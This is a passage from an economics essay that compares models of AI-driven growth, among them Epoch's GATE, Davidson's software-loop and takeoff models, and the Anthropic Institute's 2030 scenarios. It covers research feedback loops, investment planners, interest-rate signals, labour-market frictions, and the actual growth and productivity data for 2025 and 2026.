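In the right-hand column, software alone falls just short of the threshold for explosive growth, and automating a twentieth of chip research is enough to reach it. With GATE's value for software, AI would have to do almost a third of chip research. The economic loop adds a third term to each sum. If 1 percent more AI labour raised output by 0.1 percent, and the chip budget rose in line with output, each sum would increase by 0.1.

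So a sector that falls short of the threshold for explosive growth on its own can still be part of an explosion. Pessimistic default values are not what prevents an explosion in GATE. If AI labour did the research in the model, its defaults would put software and chips together well above the threshold, at least until they approached their ceilings.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years. The six years are counted from when AI can do all software research, so they are not a forecast of when growth will explode. The singularity is also a mathematical infinity, and a real economy would hit some physical limit before reaching it.

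As in the previous section, tasks that AI can't do slow the process but do not change the result if automation advances fast enough. The simulation assumes that AI can do every task in software research.

### The same economist, a much smaller number

Korinek also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's working paper, in which AI-driven research adds almost nothing by 2030. Korinek and colleagues measure the effect by the stock of ideas, which raises workers' productivity at every task. In the extreme scenario, the stock is 0.61 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, compared with 0.20 percent in the substantial scenario and 0.07 percent in the modest one.

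The calculation starts from the same kind of equation, with λ at 1 and β at 2.86, which is the familiar 3.1 converted to the model's units. Research gets about 3.5 percent of GDP, a share that rises slowly with or without AI. When AI makes GDP 32 percent higher, research spending is also 32 percent higher. This lifts the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. If the extra spending continued, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent higher, but most of that gain would take decades to arrive.

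The result is small mainly because AI can raise research effort only as much as it raises GDP, not because the horizon is short. If research effort jumped tenfold in mid-2026 and stayed there, the paper's idea equation would put the stock of ideas about 36 percent above its path without AI by the start of 2030. That gain is comparable to everything AI adds to GDP in the extreme scenario.

Korinek and colleagues attribute this to physical tasks that hold research back. In their equations, research uses the same mix of output as the rest of the economy, so physical work is as much of a bottleneck in a software laboratory as in a hospital or on a building site. That assumption is reasonable for drug trials or testing new materials, but it fits software research badly because that work is mostly thinking, programming and running experiments on computers. Software research is the sector that Davidson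 and colleagues automate completely.

The other decisive difference is that new ideas improve the AI that does the research in Davidson and colleagues' model, while in the Anthropic Institute's model they make people more productive but do not improve AI or automate anything. Each of the Institute's scenarios specifies how good AI becomes. In the extreme scenario, the productivity gain on a task done with AI rises from 57 percent in mid-2026 to 123 percent in 2030. If AI caused that improvement by doing AI research, the improvement would appear in the model as a direct gain from AI, not as an effect of research.

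The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, and Korinek has not changed his mind. Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot produce the explosion in the other paper, and they describe their research effects as "likely a lower bound". They also call the small effect surprising, which gives it too much weight, because it follows almost directly from tying research to GDP and leaving out the link from ideas back to AI.

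### Returns to software research

A common way to estimate the returns to software research is to compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research inputs have grown. If software improved faster, the returns are above one.

Estimates of the returns to research depend on which inputs are counted. According to the figures from Thompson and his co-authors cited earlier, better algorithms roughly tripled the value of each unit of training compute every year from 2014 to 2023. If researchers were the only input and their number doubled every year, the returns would be about 1.6, above the threshold of 1. But researchers also need compute for experiments. If that compute is what limits progress, and it quadrupled every year as the compute in the largest training runs did, the returns would be about 0.8, below the threshold.

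Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from the evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, though its researchers are not confident that it would. In a companion piece on three separate loops, Forethought gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 percent for a loop in which AI designs better chips and about 80 percent for one in which AI expands chip production. GATE's default values also put returns much higher for chips than for software. The high figure for production makes sense because a second chip factory is as useful as the first, unlike a second copy of an idea, which adds nothing.

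These odds are judgements, and the evidence supports roughly even odds for software. One reason to expect lower returns in future than in the past is that a software loop on a fixed stock of chips would lose the algorithmic gains that depend on growing scale.

### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

The equation for the software loop assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort, even if they share the same chips for experiments. The result changes if research combines AI researchers and experimental compute through the CES formula, with equal weights. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and compute is fixed, even an unlimited number of researchers can only double research effort. At 0.8, they can raise it 16-fold. At 1, there is no ceiling, but doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 41 percent. Better algorithms would help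 by reducing the compute each experiment needs, provided that results from small experiments still hold in large systems. There is little direct evidence on the elasticity, and a modest change in it can determine whether the loop accelerates.

Unlimited compute would not remove every constraint on research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that more researchers can help only if the work can be divided into useful pieces. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it. AI researchers would face the same limit, because some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's work. Trammell, now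 Epoch AI's head of economics, says that growth models have ignored this limit altogether.

He treats the number of researchers who can usefully work at once as something that technology can raise, for example through better tools for coordinating teams of AI agents. What matters is how quickly it rises. In the earlier example with β at 0.8, suppose the limit applies from the start:

| Rise in usable researchers for each 1% gain in software | Result |
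|---|---|
| 1% or more | singularity after 7.7 years |
| 0.9% | singularity after 15 years |
| 0.8% | steady growth, one doubling a year |

A small shortfall in coordination doubles the time until growth explodes, and a slightly larger one prevents the explosion. Trammell thinks coordination limits were rarely the main obstacle in the past, when the number of researchers grew slowly. Historical estimates of research returns are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if that number grew very fast.

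Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI agents can share code and results without years of training, which may allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. They could also become better at choosing what to study, and developers could eventually make them think less alike than copies of a single model do today. He suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. He says the question has barely been studied, although the experiment looks feasible with existing systems.

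### Caution or omission?

It is reasonable to leave the loop out of estimates of what present-day AI will add over ten years. Those estimates assume AI that helps with some existing tasks, while the loop requires AI that does most or all of the work in at least one field of research. Excluding research is harder to justify in a model that assumes AI of that kind.

GATE assumes that AI will eventually do every task, which should include research. Yet its digital workers speed up the design of chips and algorithms only by making the world richer. This is inconsistent, and Epoch says it left out TFP more broadly for convenience. The inconsistency probably makes little difference to growth in the first years of automation, when new digital workers can add 20 percentage points or more to annual growth. It matters more for the date of full automation, which a software loop could bring forward considerably,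 and for growth afterwards, which would keep rising instead of levelling off.

The error lowers GATE's forecasts, so it can't explain why they are so much higher than other economists' estimates. It doesn't count as caution either, because a cautious modeller who didn't know whether returns to software research were 0.8 or 1.6 would run the model with both values and report how much the dates changed.

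Korinek and colleagues have a better defence, because their scenarios stop in 2030 and take AI progress as given. A user who expects a software explosion can enter larger gains from AI and see the effect on wages and output, but can't use the model to judge whether those gains are likely.

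## Who decides how much is invested?

All of these loops require spending on chips and research, and the rule a modeller picks for how much is invested can matter as much as the technology. The economy in which a robot costs the same as a machine grew by 5.6 percent a year when people saved a fifth of output. With the same robots, a planner with GATE's default preferences would save about 65 percent, and the economy would grow by 30 percent a year.

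### GATE's planner

GATE has one imaginary decision-maker for the whole world, who maximises the welfare integral given in the first section. By default impatience, β, is 5 percent a year, and η, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, is 1.45. Each year the planner divides world output between five uses:

Output = consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital

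The planner also splits computing power between training and running AI, and assigns people to tasks. To find the best plan, *GATE* starts with a guess at the choices for each of the next 160 years and adjusts them until welfare stops rising. If another dollar of chips would add more to welfare than another dollar of consumption, the planner buys more chips, so in the finished plan the last dollar adds equally to welfare wherever it is spent.

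Left at that, the planner would build far too fast. As soon as chips promised a higher return than factories, every saved dollar would go into chips. Adjustment costs prevent this by making hurried building expensive. For chips they are steep, since doubling the stock within a year costs ten times the list price. For all other capital the rule is milder:

Cost = I + a × I² / 2K

Here I is the new capital, K is the existing stock and a is one year. Increasing the stock by a tenth adds 5 percent to the cost of the new capital, and doubling it adds 50 percent. If the planner spends a sum equal to the whole existing stock, 73 percent becomes new capital and 27 percent goes to adjustment costs. GATE's appendix mistakenly swaps these shares, putting the loss at about 70 percent.

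How much the planner saves depends heavily on η. In the robot economy, ignoring adjustment costs, the Ramsey rule gives:

| η | Share of output saved | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 43% |
| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 65% | 30% |
| 3 | 36% | 14% |
| 6 | 23% | 7% |

Users of GATE can choose any value in this range. To set the default, Epoch started with a survey of published estimates, whose average for the United States implies an η of about 1.7. Epoch then chose a lower value because people in richer countries seem more willing to postpone consumption, and people in the model soon become much richer. This reasoning is partly circular, since a lower η also makes growth faster. Estimates of η based on financial markets are much higher.

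Epoch took the default for β from the discount rates that governments use to assess public projects. Those rates usually include an allowance for people being richer in future, which GATE already accounts for through η. This double counting probably makes GATE's planner too impatient, and correcting it would raise investment.

### When a plan and a market agree

Planner models are standard in macroeconomics, so using one is not a sign that technologists don't understand markets. The planner does not represent a world government. Frank Ramsey set out the basic problem in 1928, and Fradkin remarks in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* that almost all of Charles Jones's papers use a single representative household. Economists like the method because, under certain conditions, it is an easier way to work out what a market would do.

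If households can lend at an interest rate r, they postpone spending as long as the interest more than makes up for the wait, so their consumption grows at (r − β)/η. Firms borrow at the same rate and buy machines until the last one earns only r. Together, these separate decisions produce the same rule as the planner's.

Golub notes in the review of GATE for Epoch AI that this works if markets are sufficiently complete and research has no spillovers. Complete markets let people trade claims on future goods and insure against any outcome. Each buyer and seller must also be too small to influence prices.

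AI research doesn't fit these conditions. Rivals can copy a better algorithm, so its inventor receives only part of the benefit. If competition drove the price of AI work down to the cost of running a model, nobody would earn back the cost of training it. AI companies therefore need some market power to invest at all.

Other spillovers are harmful. Golub mentions loss of control over weapons and biological hazards, as well as political instability. Developers don't pay for any of these harms, so it isn't obvious that private companies do too little AI research from society's point of view, even if they capture only a small part of its benefits.

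*GATE* deals with the beneficial spillovers through an optional "research wedge", ξ, which makes the planner treat a research budget of R as though it were only R/ξ. Potlogea and Ho set ξ to 10. With λ at 0.14, dividing the research budget by ten lowers the pace the planner expects by only 28 percent. *GATE*'s appendix describes a much stronger wedge, one that underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ξ. The wedge does not apply to spending on chips.

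GATE has no markets, so it produces no wages or interest rates. Readers can see average consumption rise but can't tell whether people who live on their wages share in it. They also can't check the model early against bond and share prices, which respond to what investors expect and so could contradict a forecast years before output figures did. *GATE* acknowledges both gaps and lists a market version as a priority.

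The equations do imply an interest rate, because the Ramsey rule also works in reverse:

r = β + η × growth of consumption per person

With GATE's defaults, the implied interest rate is about 8 percent when consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and 34 percent when it grows by 20 percent. Reporting this rate would have let readers compare it with bond yields.

### The 25 trillion dollar plan

Under the default settings, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. The world saves about 27 percent of its output in total, so that spending would have required giving up nearly all other investment or cutting consumption by about a third.

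Actual spending was far lower. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* adds up investment by the companies that run the largest data centres. The last column compares that total with the $110 trillion that GATE uses for world output.

| Year | Investment by the largest data-centre companies | Share of $110 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | 0.2% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 0.4% |
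| 2026 (expected) | $777 billion | 0.7% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion | 1% |

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $515 billion on capital expenditure in the first three quarters of 2026. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and their own guidance for the full year is $720 to $740 billion.

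These totals are only a rough measure of AI investment. They include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, but leave out many smaller builders and some deals that companies keep off their balance sheets. Even if the true figure for 2025 were twice as high, GATE's plan would be 30 times larger.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the plan more realistic. The research wedge alone hardly changed it. When they also added investors' doubts about full automation, the planner still spent about 15 percent of world output, around 40 times what the largest companies invested in 2025.

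They offer two explanations. The world may be investing far too little in AI, or GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They can't identify the main cause, but think the result should shift opinion at least somewhat towards the view that the world is underinvesting.

They argue for such large spending on the grounds that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated AI would capture much of it. Reaching full automation sooner could then justify enormous sums. This explains why a private investor might be eager to spend, but it is a poor guide to what a planner should do. A planner who cares about the average household sees no gain when a dollar of wages becomes a dollar of profit, and counts only the extra output.

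GATE's cost formula allows a more direct test of the underinvestment reading. The model starts with about $10 billion worth of chips at list price. If all $25 trillion were spent on hardware, the rush would raise prices so much that it would buy chips with a list price of only about $55 billion. The planner would willingly pay about $50 million for the last H100, instead of $30,000.

Part of this absurdity comes from the small starting stock. With 30 times as many chips at the start, in line with the higher of two estimates that Epoch marked down, the same spending would push the cost of the last H100 to about $4 million. Even then, a company that captured a tenth of the benefit should be willing to pay $400,000 for a $30,000 chip. A chip's owner can charge for every hour of its use, so spillovers are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

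The remaining possibility is that investors doubt more compute will automate work as quickly and completely as GATE's curve implies. The evidence for that curve is thin, and the companies know what their present systems earn, though investors could still be wrong. Potlogea and Ho also mention future regulation and taxes and the unknown cost of robots. These would all give a well-informed investor good reason to spend less than GATE's planner.

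The cost formula is a likely source of error because it assumes that a higher price always buys more chips. A factory that takes two years to build can't deliver this year at any price. Recent company reports suggest that supply limits spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with data-centre capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an earlier edition of the same series, quotes Alphabet as saying it raised its plans mainly because capacity was arriving faster. With a hard limit on deliveries, the best plan would cost much less and automation would come later.

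Finance is another limit that the planner doesn't face. Epoch AI uses regulatory filings to compare cash investment with cash from operations at five large technology companies, and finds that on current trends investment will use up all the cash from operations. The companies would then need to borrow more or raise money from shareholders. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that investors are already watching closely for returns. In complete markets, a company could borrow against the future value of automation, but real lenders don't know which company will win or how governments will tax the winner.

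Misspecification is the better explanation for most of the gap. Some underinvestment is still plausible. Spending has more than tripled in two years, as one would expect if companies had started by investing too little, but they would also spend more if they were racing one another or following a fashion.

The default run's figures for later years, including growth of 23 percent in 2027, depend on the world having spent the $25 trillion. *GATE* suggests that researchers adjust the model to match current spending on compute, which would be a better starting point for a forecast.

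### Assumed spending and fixed saving rates

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model avoids the problem by having no planner. The modeller assumes how fast AI's share of spending rises. According to a summary by the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

An assumed growth rate can start from what companies actually spend, but it is hard to know how long to continue it. Investment by the largest data-centre companies is on course to grow by 87 percent in 2026. At that rate it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2030 and pass $25 trillion in 2032. The forecasts that Vanguard collected show it levelling off at $1.2 trillion in 2030. Davidson's rule gives no basis for choosing between these paths, because spending in it doesn't depend on whether earlier spending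 earned a return.

Benzell wants something similar for saving as a whole. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, he says that a year before GATE came out, he told Tamay Besiroglu, one of its developers, to use a fixed saving rate. He thinks the welfare function only determines that rate, and does so in an unrealistic and hard-to-follow way. Users could instead enter a rate and see the results. Governments also influence saving by running deficits or paying for a national AI programme, and GATE includes neither.

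He is right that the welfare function hides an important assumption. Few readers could guess that raising η from 1.45 to 3 cuts the robot economy's growth from 30 percent to 14 percent, but most can judge whether people would really save 65 percent of their income. A fixed saving rate alone is too simple, though, because the modeller still has to say how much of the saving goes to chips, and people might save more if returns rose to 40 percent. Running the model at several saving rates would partly address this, and the results could be reported alongside the planner's answer.

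### Who does the saving?

Models that use a planner or a fixed saving rate leave out who receives the income. Under full automation, nearly all of it goes to the owners of machines, so their saving rate largely determines the economy's. The robot economy grows by 0.3 percent a year if owners save a tenth of their income, and by 21 percent if they save half.

Overlapping-generations models capture this kind of effect by following people through their lives. Workers typically save for retirement and retired people spend their savings, so a shift from wages to capital income also moves income between age groups. Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, use a model with 17 regions, people of every age up to 100 and three skill levels. Firms in each region choose whether to adopt new technology that uses more capital and less labour.

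In their main scenario, labour's share of US income falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and capital's share rises from 34 percent to 60 percent by 2060. US output in 2050 is 71 percent above its usual path according to the summary, or 75 percent according to the main text. Either way, annual growth is about 2 percentage points higher. World output in 2050 is almost unchanged.

A shortage of saving explains the contrast. Firms in rich countries want to invest more, while people who expect to be better off later spend their savings. As a result, interest rates rise and the world builds up capital more slowly until mid-century. Investors move money out of countries where labour is cheap and automation isn't yet profitable, so China can't adopt the newest technology until 2046.

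*The Global Transition* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) updates this work with newer population forecasts. In its projections, without faster automation, the United States produces 14.4 percent of world output in 2100 and China 14.9 percent. If capital's share of income grows ten times as fast as it has recently, the US share of output rises to 25.3 percent and China's to 16.9 percent.

Growth is lower in these models partly because they assume much weaker AI than GATE does, not only because their treatment of saving is more realistic. In them, capital's share stops well short of 100 percent. But they show that scarce saving can delay a boom for decades and determine where it happens. GATE can't show either effect because it treats the world as a single economy with a single household.

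### Races between companies

Competition can push investment above the planner's level as well as below it. Suppose five companies have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $100 billion. Each can justify spending up to $20 billion, so together they may spend the full $100 billion. If one well-funded effort would have been enough, the other $80 billion is wasted.

Golub says companies might overinvest in the short run to gain a stronger claim on monopoly profits. Benzell worries more about duplicated training runs. Fradkin guesses that underinvestment is the larger problem, because the inventors of widely useful technologies usually capture little of their value. Nobody in the debate estimates the net effect.

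Duplication also makes total spending a poor measure of progress, since companies in a race might spend more than the planner would and still end up with less capable AI. GATE cannot represent this waste because it turns each year's spending into a single stock of compute and a single largest training run.

### What interest rates can reveal

Interest rates are another sign of what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise well before transformative AI arrived. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, summarises their reasoning, which rests on the Ramsey rule. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must pay them more interest. Expecting a catastrophe has the same effect, because people may not live to spend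 their savings. Benzell and Ye note that this reasoning led Halperin to conclude that AGI was not imminent.

How strong the signal would be depends on how confident investors are. Suppose β is 1 percent and η is 1. Consumption will either grow by 2 percent a year for ten years, or do so for five years and then grow by 30 percent a year for the next five. The real interest rate on a ten-year bond would be:

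| Chance of the boom | Real interest rate on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| Certain | 16% |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a boom within ten years. They are weak evidence on whether investors see a one in ten chance of one, because many other things can also move interest rates by less than a point. The calculation also assumes that the people who lend will share in the boom. Workers who expect to lose their wages to AI have a reason to save more, which would push rates down.

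Maresca adds competition between households to this argument. In his model, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and each household receives control of AI workers in proportion to the capital it owns. The total number of AI workers is fixed. Every household saves more to get a larger share, but because they all do so, no household's share grows, and they all consume less before AI arrives.

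The extra saving lowers what capital earns in production, but people still hold capital because it gives them a claim on AI workers. Bonds carry no such claim, so they have to pay higher interest. In Maresca's main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the race.

Those figures depend on the assumption that nobody can build more AI workers, which is the opposite of GATE's central mechanism. Maresca also assumes that every household believes the arrival dates predicted by Cotra and by the forecasting site Metaculus, though he thinks most people probably expect nothing like that. Real interest rates in rich countries have stayed far below 10 percent, so either most savers don't believe those predictions, or they don't expect their wealth to determine how much AI they control.

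## How far ahead do the models look, and how have the first years turned out?

The growth models cover periods ranging from a few quarters to more than a century. Which parts of the economy a modeller can safely leave out depends on the length of the period.

| Model | How far it runs | What it leaves out or takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Central banks and budget offices | one to three years in detail | changes in the trend of technology |
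| Korinek and colleagues | mid-2026 to the start of 2030 | robots, recessions, sticky prices |
| Acemoglu | ten years, with no path in between | unemployment, retraining, further progress in AI |
| Jones and Tonetti | to 2075 and beyond | recessions, unemployment |
| GATE | results for coming decades, from a 160-year plan | recessions, unemployment, retraining, slow adoption |

### What a longer view lets a modeller ignore

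A recession that permanently lowers output by 4 percent reduces average growth over a two-year forecast by 2 percentage points a year, which could eliminate growth entirely. Over thirty years the reduction is only 0.14 points a year, so a growth theorist can ignore it. Sticky prices matter to central banks because firms that are slow to cut prices and wages respond to weak demand by cutting output and jobs. Most prices adjust within a year or two, so a ten-year model can leave out price stickiness.

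Unemployment, retraining and slow adoption are also temporary, but a modeller can ignore them only if they pass quickly compared with the change under study. If firms always take two years to put a new AI capability to work, and the economy's potential output grows by 3 percent a year, actual output stays 6 percent below potential. If potential output grows by 25 percent a year, the gap is 36 percent.

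GATE has a long horizon, but much of the change it projects comes in the first few years. Its default run gives 23 percent growth for 2027. At that rate, output doubles in under three and a half years, which is less time than many people need to train for a new occupation. The usual justification for leaving out adjustment doesn't apply to those years. It works better for later years, because a constant two-year delay eventually has no effect on the growth rate and only makes everything happen two years later.

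### A model that stops in 2030

At the other extreme, Korinek and colleagues simulate only three and a half years of the US economy, month by month, in the Anthropic Institute's working paper. Their model includes workers who lose their jobs and have to look for new ones. Charles Jones, the best-known advocate of the weak-links argument, co-wrote the paper.

The model divides work into single performances of a task, such as one contract review, so AI can handle some reviews while people handle the rest. In its simplest form, the productivity effect is

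TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × share of tasks AI affects × share of those done with AI × gain per task

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the gain is in logarithms. In the substantial scenario this comes to 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent by 2030. Acemoglu's formula has the same shape.

The scenarios differ in what AI can do and in how hard it is on workers:

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
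|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on a task done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
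| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and unemployment would stay at 3.8 percent. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, but capital income is 81 percent higher.

Unemployment arises because wages and hiring both respond slowly. About 62 percent of workers have cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), and AI affects only those jobs. As AI takes over tasks, firms want fewer cognitive workers at the going wage. A lower wage would keep more of them employed, but each year the wage moves only halfway to that lower level. Firms cut jobs by not replacing workers who quit, and make the remaining cuts through layoffs. The laid-off workers mostly look for the kind of job they had. An hour spent searching in the other group of occupations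 is normally only 17 percent as effective as an hour spent searching in one's own, and only 4 percent as effective in the extreme scenario. Employers in the growing occupations also advertise only some of the extra jobs each month.

The model's weakest point is its account of where the extra capital comes from over such a short horizon. Most of the extra GDP comes from this capital. In the substantial scenario, TFP adds about 3 percent to GDP, a 14 percent larger capital stock adds between 5 and 6 percent, and unemployment subtracts about half a percent. Capital starts out worth 3.5 years of output, and the scenarios have 3.5 years to run, so adding 1 percent to the capital stock takes extra investment of about 1 percent of GDP a year. That comes to roughly 14 percent of GDP a year in the substantial scenario and more than half of GDP a year in the extreme scenario, where the capital stock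 is 56 percent larger.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital respond more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that data centres take only a year or two to build and that investors worldwide can pay for them. This argument may be good enough for the substantial scenario, but for the extreme one it is hardly more believable than GATE's 25 trillion dollar plan. When they make capital a third as responsive, GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent, and even that needs extra investment of about a third of GDP a year.

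The model stops in 2030 largely because it has no robots, and leaving them out would become less believable the longer the simulation ran. Growth of 15 percent also couldn't last in the model. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030 and can do at most 62 percent, so growth is fast while AI's share rises quickly but must slow as it nears that limit.

Anthropic's data on the use of Claude provide the model's starting figure for affected tasks and a guide to how often AI replaces a worker. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in readers expecting a lot of it, although a forecast of 12 percent unemployment is an unlikely way to promote it. The paper gives no probabilities, and its online version lets anyone change the inputs, so a bias would show mainly in the range of scenarios. The low end of that range does look high, because none of the three scenarios is as slow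 as Acemoglu's estimate. In the modest scenario, AI raises TFP by 0.7 percent by 2030, a gain that Acemoglu's formula takes until about 2034 to produce, yet Korinek and colleagues describe that scenario as only slightly above his estimate.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran each complete set of answers through the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. This agreement is better evidence of public opinion than of what will happen to the economy. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

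### Workers who move at once, or never

In GATE, displaced workers either switch to the remaining tasks at once (the default) or never switch. The Anthropic Institute's model falls between the two. In its extreme scenario, cognitive jobs equal to about 13 percent of the labour force disappear by 2030. By then, displaced workers equal to about 5 percent of the labour force have moved to other occupations, and those equal to the other 8 percent are unemployed.

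The extreme scenario also shows how much this affects output. The first row below comes from solving the model's equations with no frictions, and the other three are published results.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | GDP, compared with no AI | Unemployment | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers move freely | +44% | 3.8% | +7% |
| Wages adjust at once, few people move | +37% | 3.1% | −42% |
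| Standard settings | +32% | 11.9% | −12% |
| Very sticky wages | +29% | 15.2% | +3% |

Frictions have a moderate effect on GDP and a much larger one on workers. The standard settings reduce output by about 8 percent compared with free movement. In GATE, with 30 percent of tasks automated, switching from free movement to none lowers the ceiling on the labour term by about a third. The figures are not strictly comparable, since GATE's ceiling assumes unlimited machine work. Even so, free movement looks like the less misleading of GATE's two settings for studying output. Neither setting is suitable for studying wages or jobs, because GATE has no wages or unemployment.

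Slow adoption matters more for output than slow retraining. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI does about 10 percent of the work within the tasks it affects. They start from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of US firms, accounting for 32 percent of employment, used AI in late 2025, then adjust downward because firms that have AI use it for few tasks and only some of the time. With 14 percent of tasks affected and the paper's range of gains per task, the formula implies AI has so far raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent. If firms used AI every time they did one of those tasks, the gain would be ten times as large.

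GATE leaves out this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for. Once AI can do a task in the model, only the supply of compute limits how much of the task AI does. This omission is serious for the first years of a simulation, and Potlogea and Ho accept the criticism that GATE doesn't explicitly model how technology spreads through the economy.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, three months after GATE came out, Potlogea and Ho called its figure of 23 percent world growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely" to prove correct. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at around one in a thousand. Benzell said growth that high would be easiest to reach as a rebound, if much of the economy were destroyed in 2026. Fradkin said two years was too short to change the housing stock, clinical trials, politics, or patients' willingness to let robots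 operate on them.

World growth has stayed ordinary. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) gives the IMF's October figures, and *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the OECD's forecasts of 4 December.

| Growth, percent | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, IMF | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| World, OECD | | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| United States, IMF | | 2.3 | 2.3 |
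| World, GATE default | | | 23 |

The year 2027 hasn't begun, but official growth forecasts for it would have to be about 20 percentage points too low for GATE's default projection to be right. The OECD also expects 3.3 percent growth in 2028.

Oil has affected these numbers at least as visibly as AI. IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026, which Kurtenbach reports is an increase of nearly 41 percent. IMF economists say the AI boom, which they assume will moderate, is offsetting some of the damage. Euronews' *Global economy to grow 3.2% in 2026 despite energy shock, OECD says* (2026) also credits AI investment with supporting growth. This support comes from building data centres and making chips, which adds to GDP whether or not the systems later make anyone more productive. Task-based estimates such as Acemoglu's don't count it.

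US productivity figures are better, though not remarkable. Output per hour in nonfarm business rose by 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Much of that growth came in the latest quarter, when productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In the other three quarters it grew at an annual rate of about 1.6 percent. Manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3 percent in the third quarter.

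Korinek and colleagues assume that output per worker would grow by 1.67 percent a year without AI. An extra 0.4 points is about as much as AI could plausibly have added, but productivity growth varies by more than that for many other reasons. OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* suggests that part of the recent rise in the United States may come from workers having more capital because of AI. If so, that part of the rise is little help in judging whether AI has raised TFP. According to the OECD, whether it does depends on how widely firms adopt AI and on what else they invest in, including skills.

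### How the low estimates are doing

Ordinary growth doesn't confirm Acemoglu's estimate, because the 0.07 percentage points a year he expects from AI is too small to detect in growth figures. With four weeks of 2026 left, the OECD raised its growth forecast for the year by 0.3 points, about four times that amount. His inputs are easier to check. The last column shows the Anthropic Institute's starting values.

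| | Acemoglu, for about 2034 | Korinek and colleagues, for mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 14% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 10% |
| Cost saving on a task | 27% | 26–36% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| Resulting TFP gain | 0.7% | 0.25–0.4% |

His assumption about cost savings has been reasonably consistent with field trial results, though it is at the low end. The time saving estimated from conversations with Claude is about 80 percent. Korinek and colleagues use only about a quarter of that gain in their starting values, presumably because time saved in a conversation is not the same as money saved by a firm.

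Adoption is ahead of his schedule. After a little over two years, AI has delivered between a third and a half of the productivity gain that he expected in ten. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, so reaching even a third of his total this early suggests that the decade's gain will be well above his forecast. The 14 percent for affected tasks probably understates the lead, because it includes only tasks for which people already use Claude significantly, while his 20 percent includes tasks where AI could help but nobody uses it yet. But the 10 percent is a judgement, and if the true figure were 5 percent, the gains would be roughly on his schedule.

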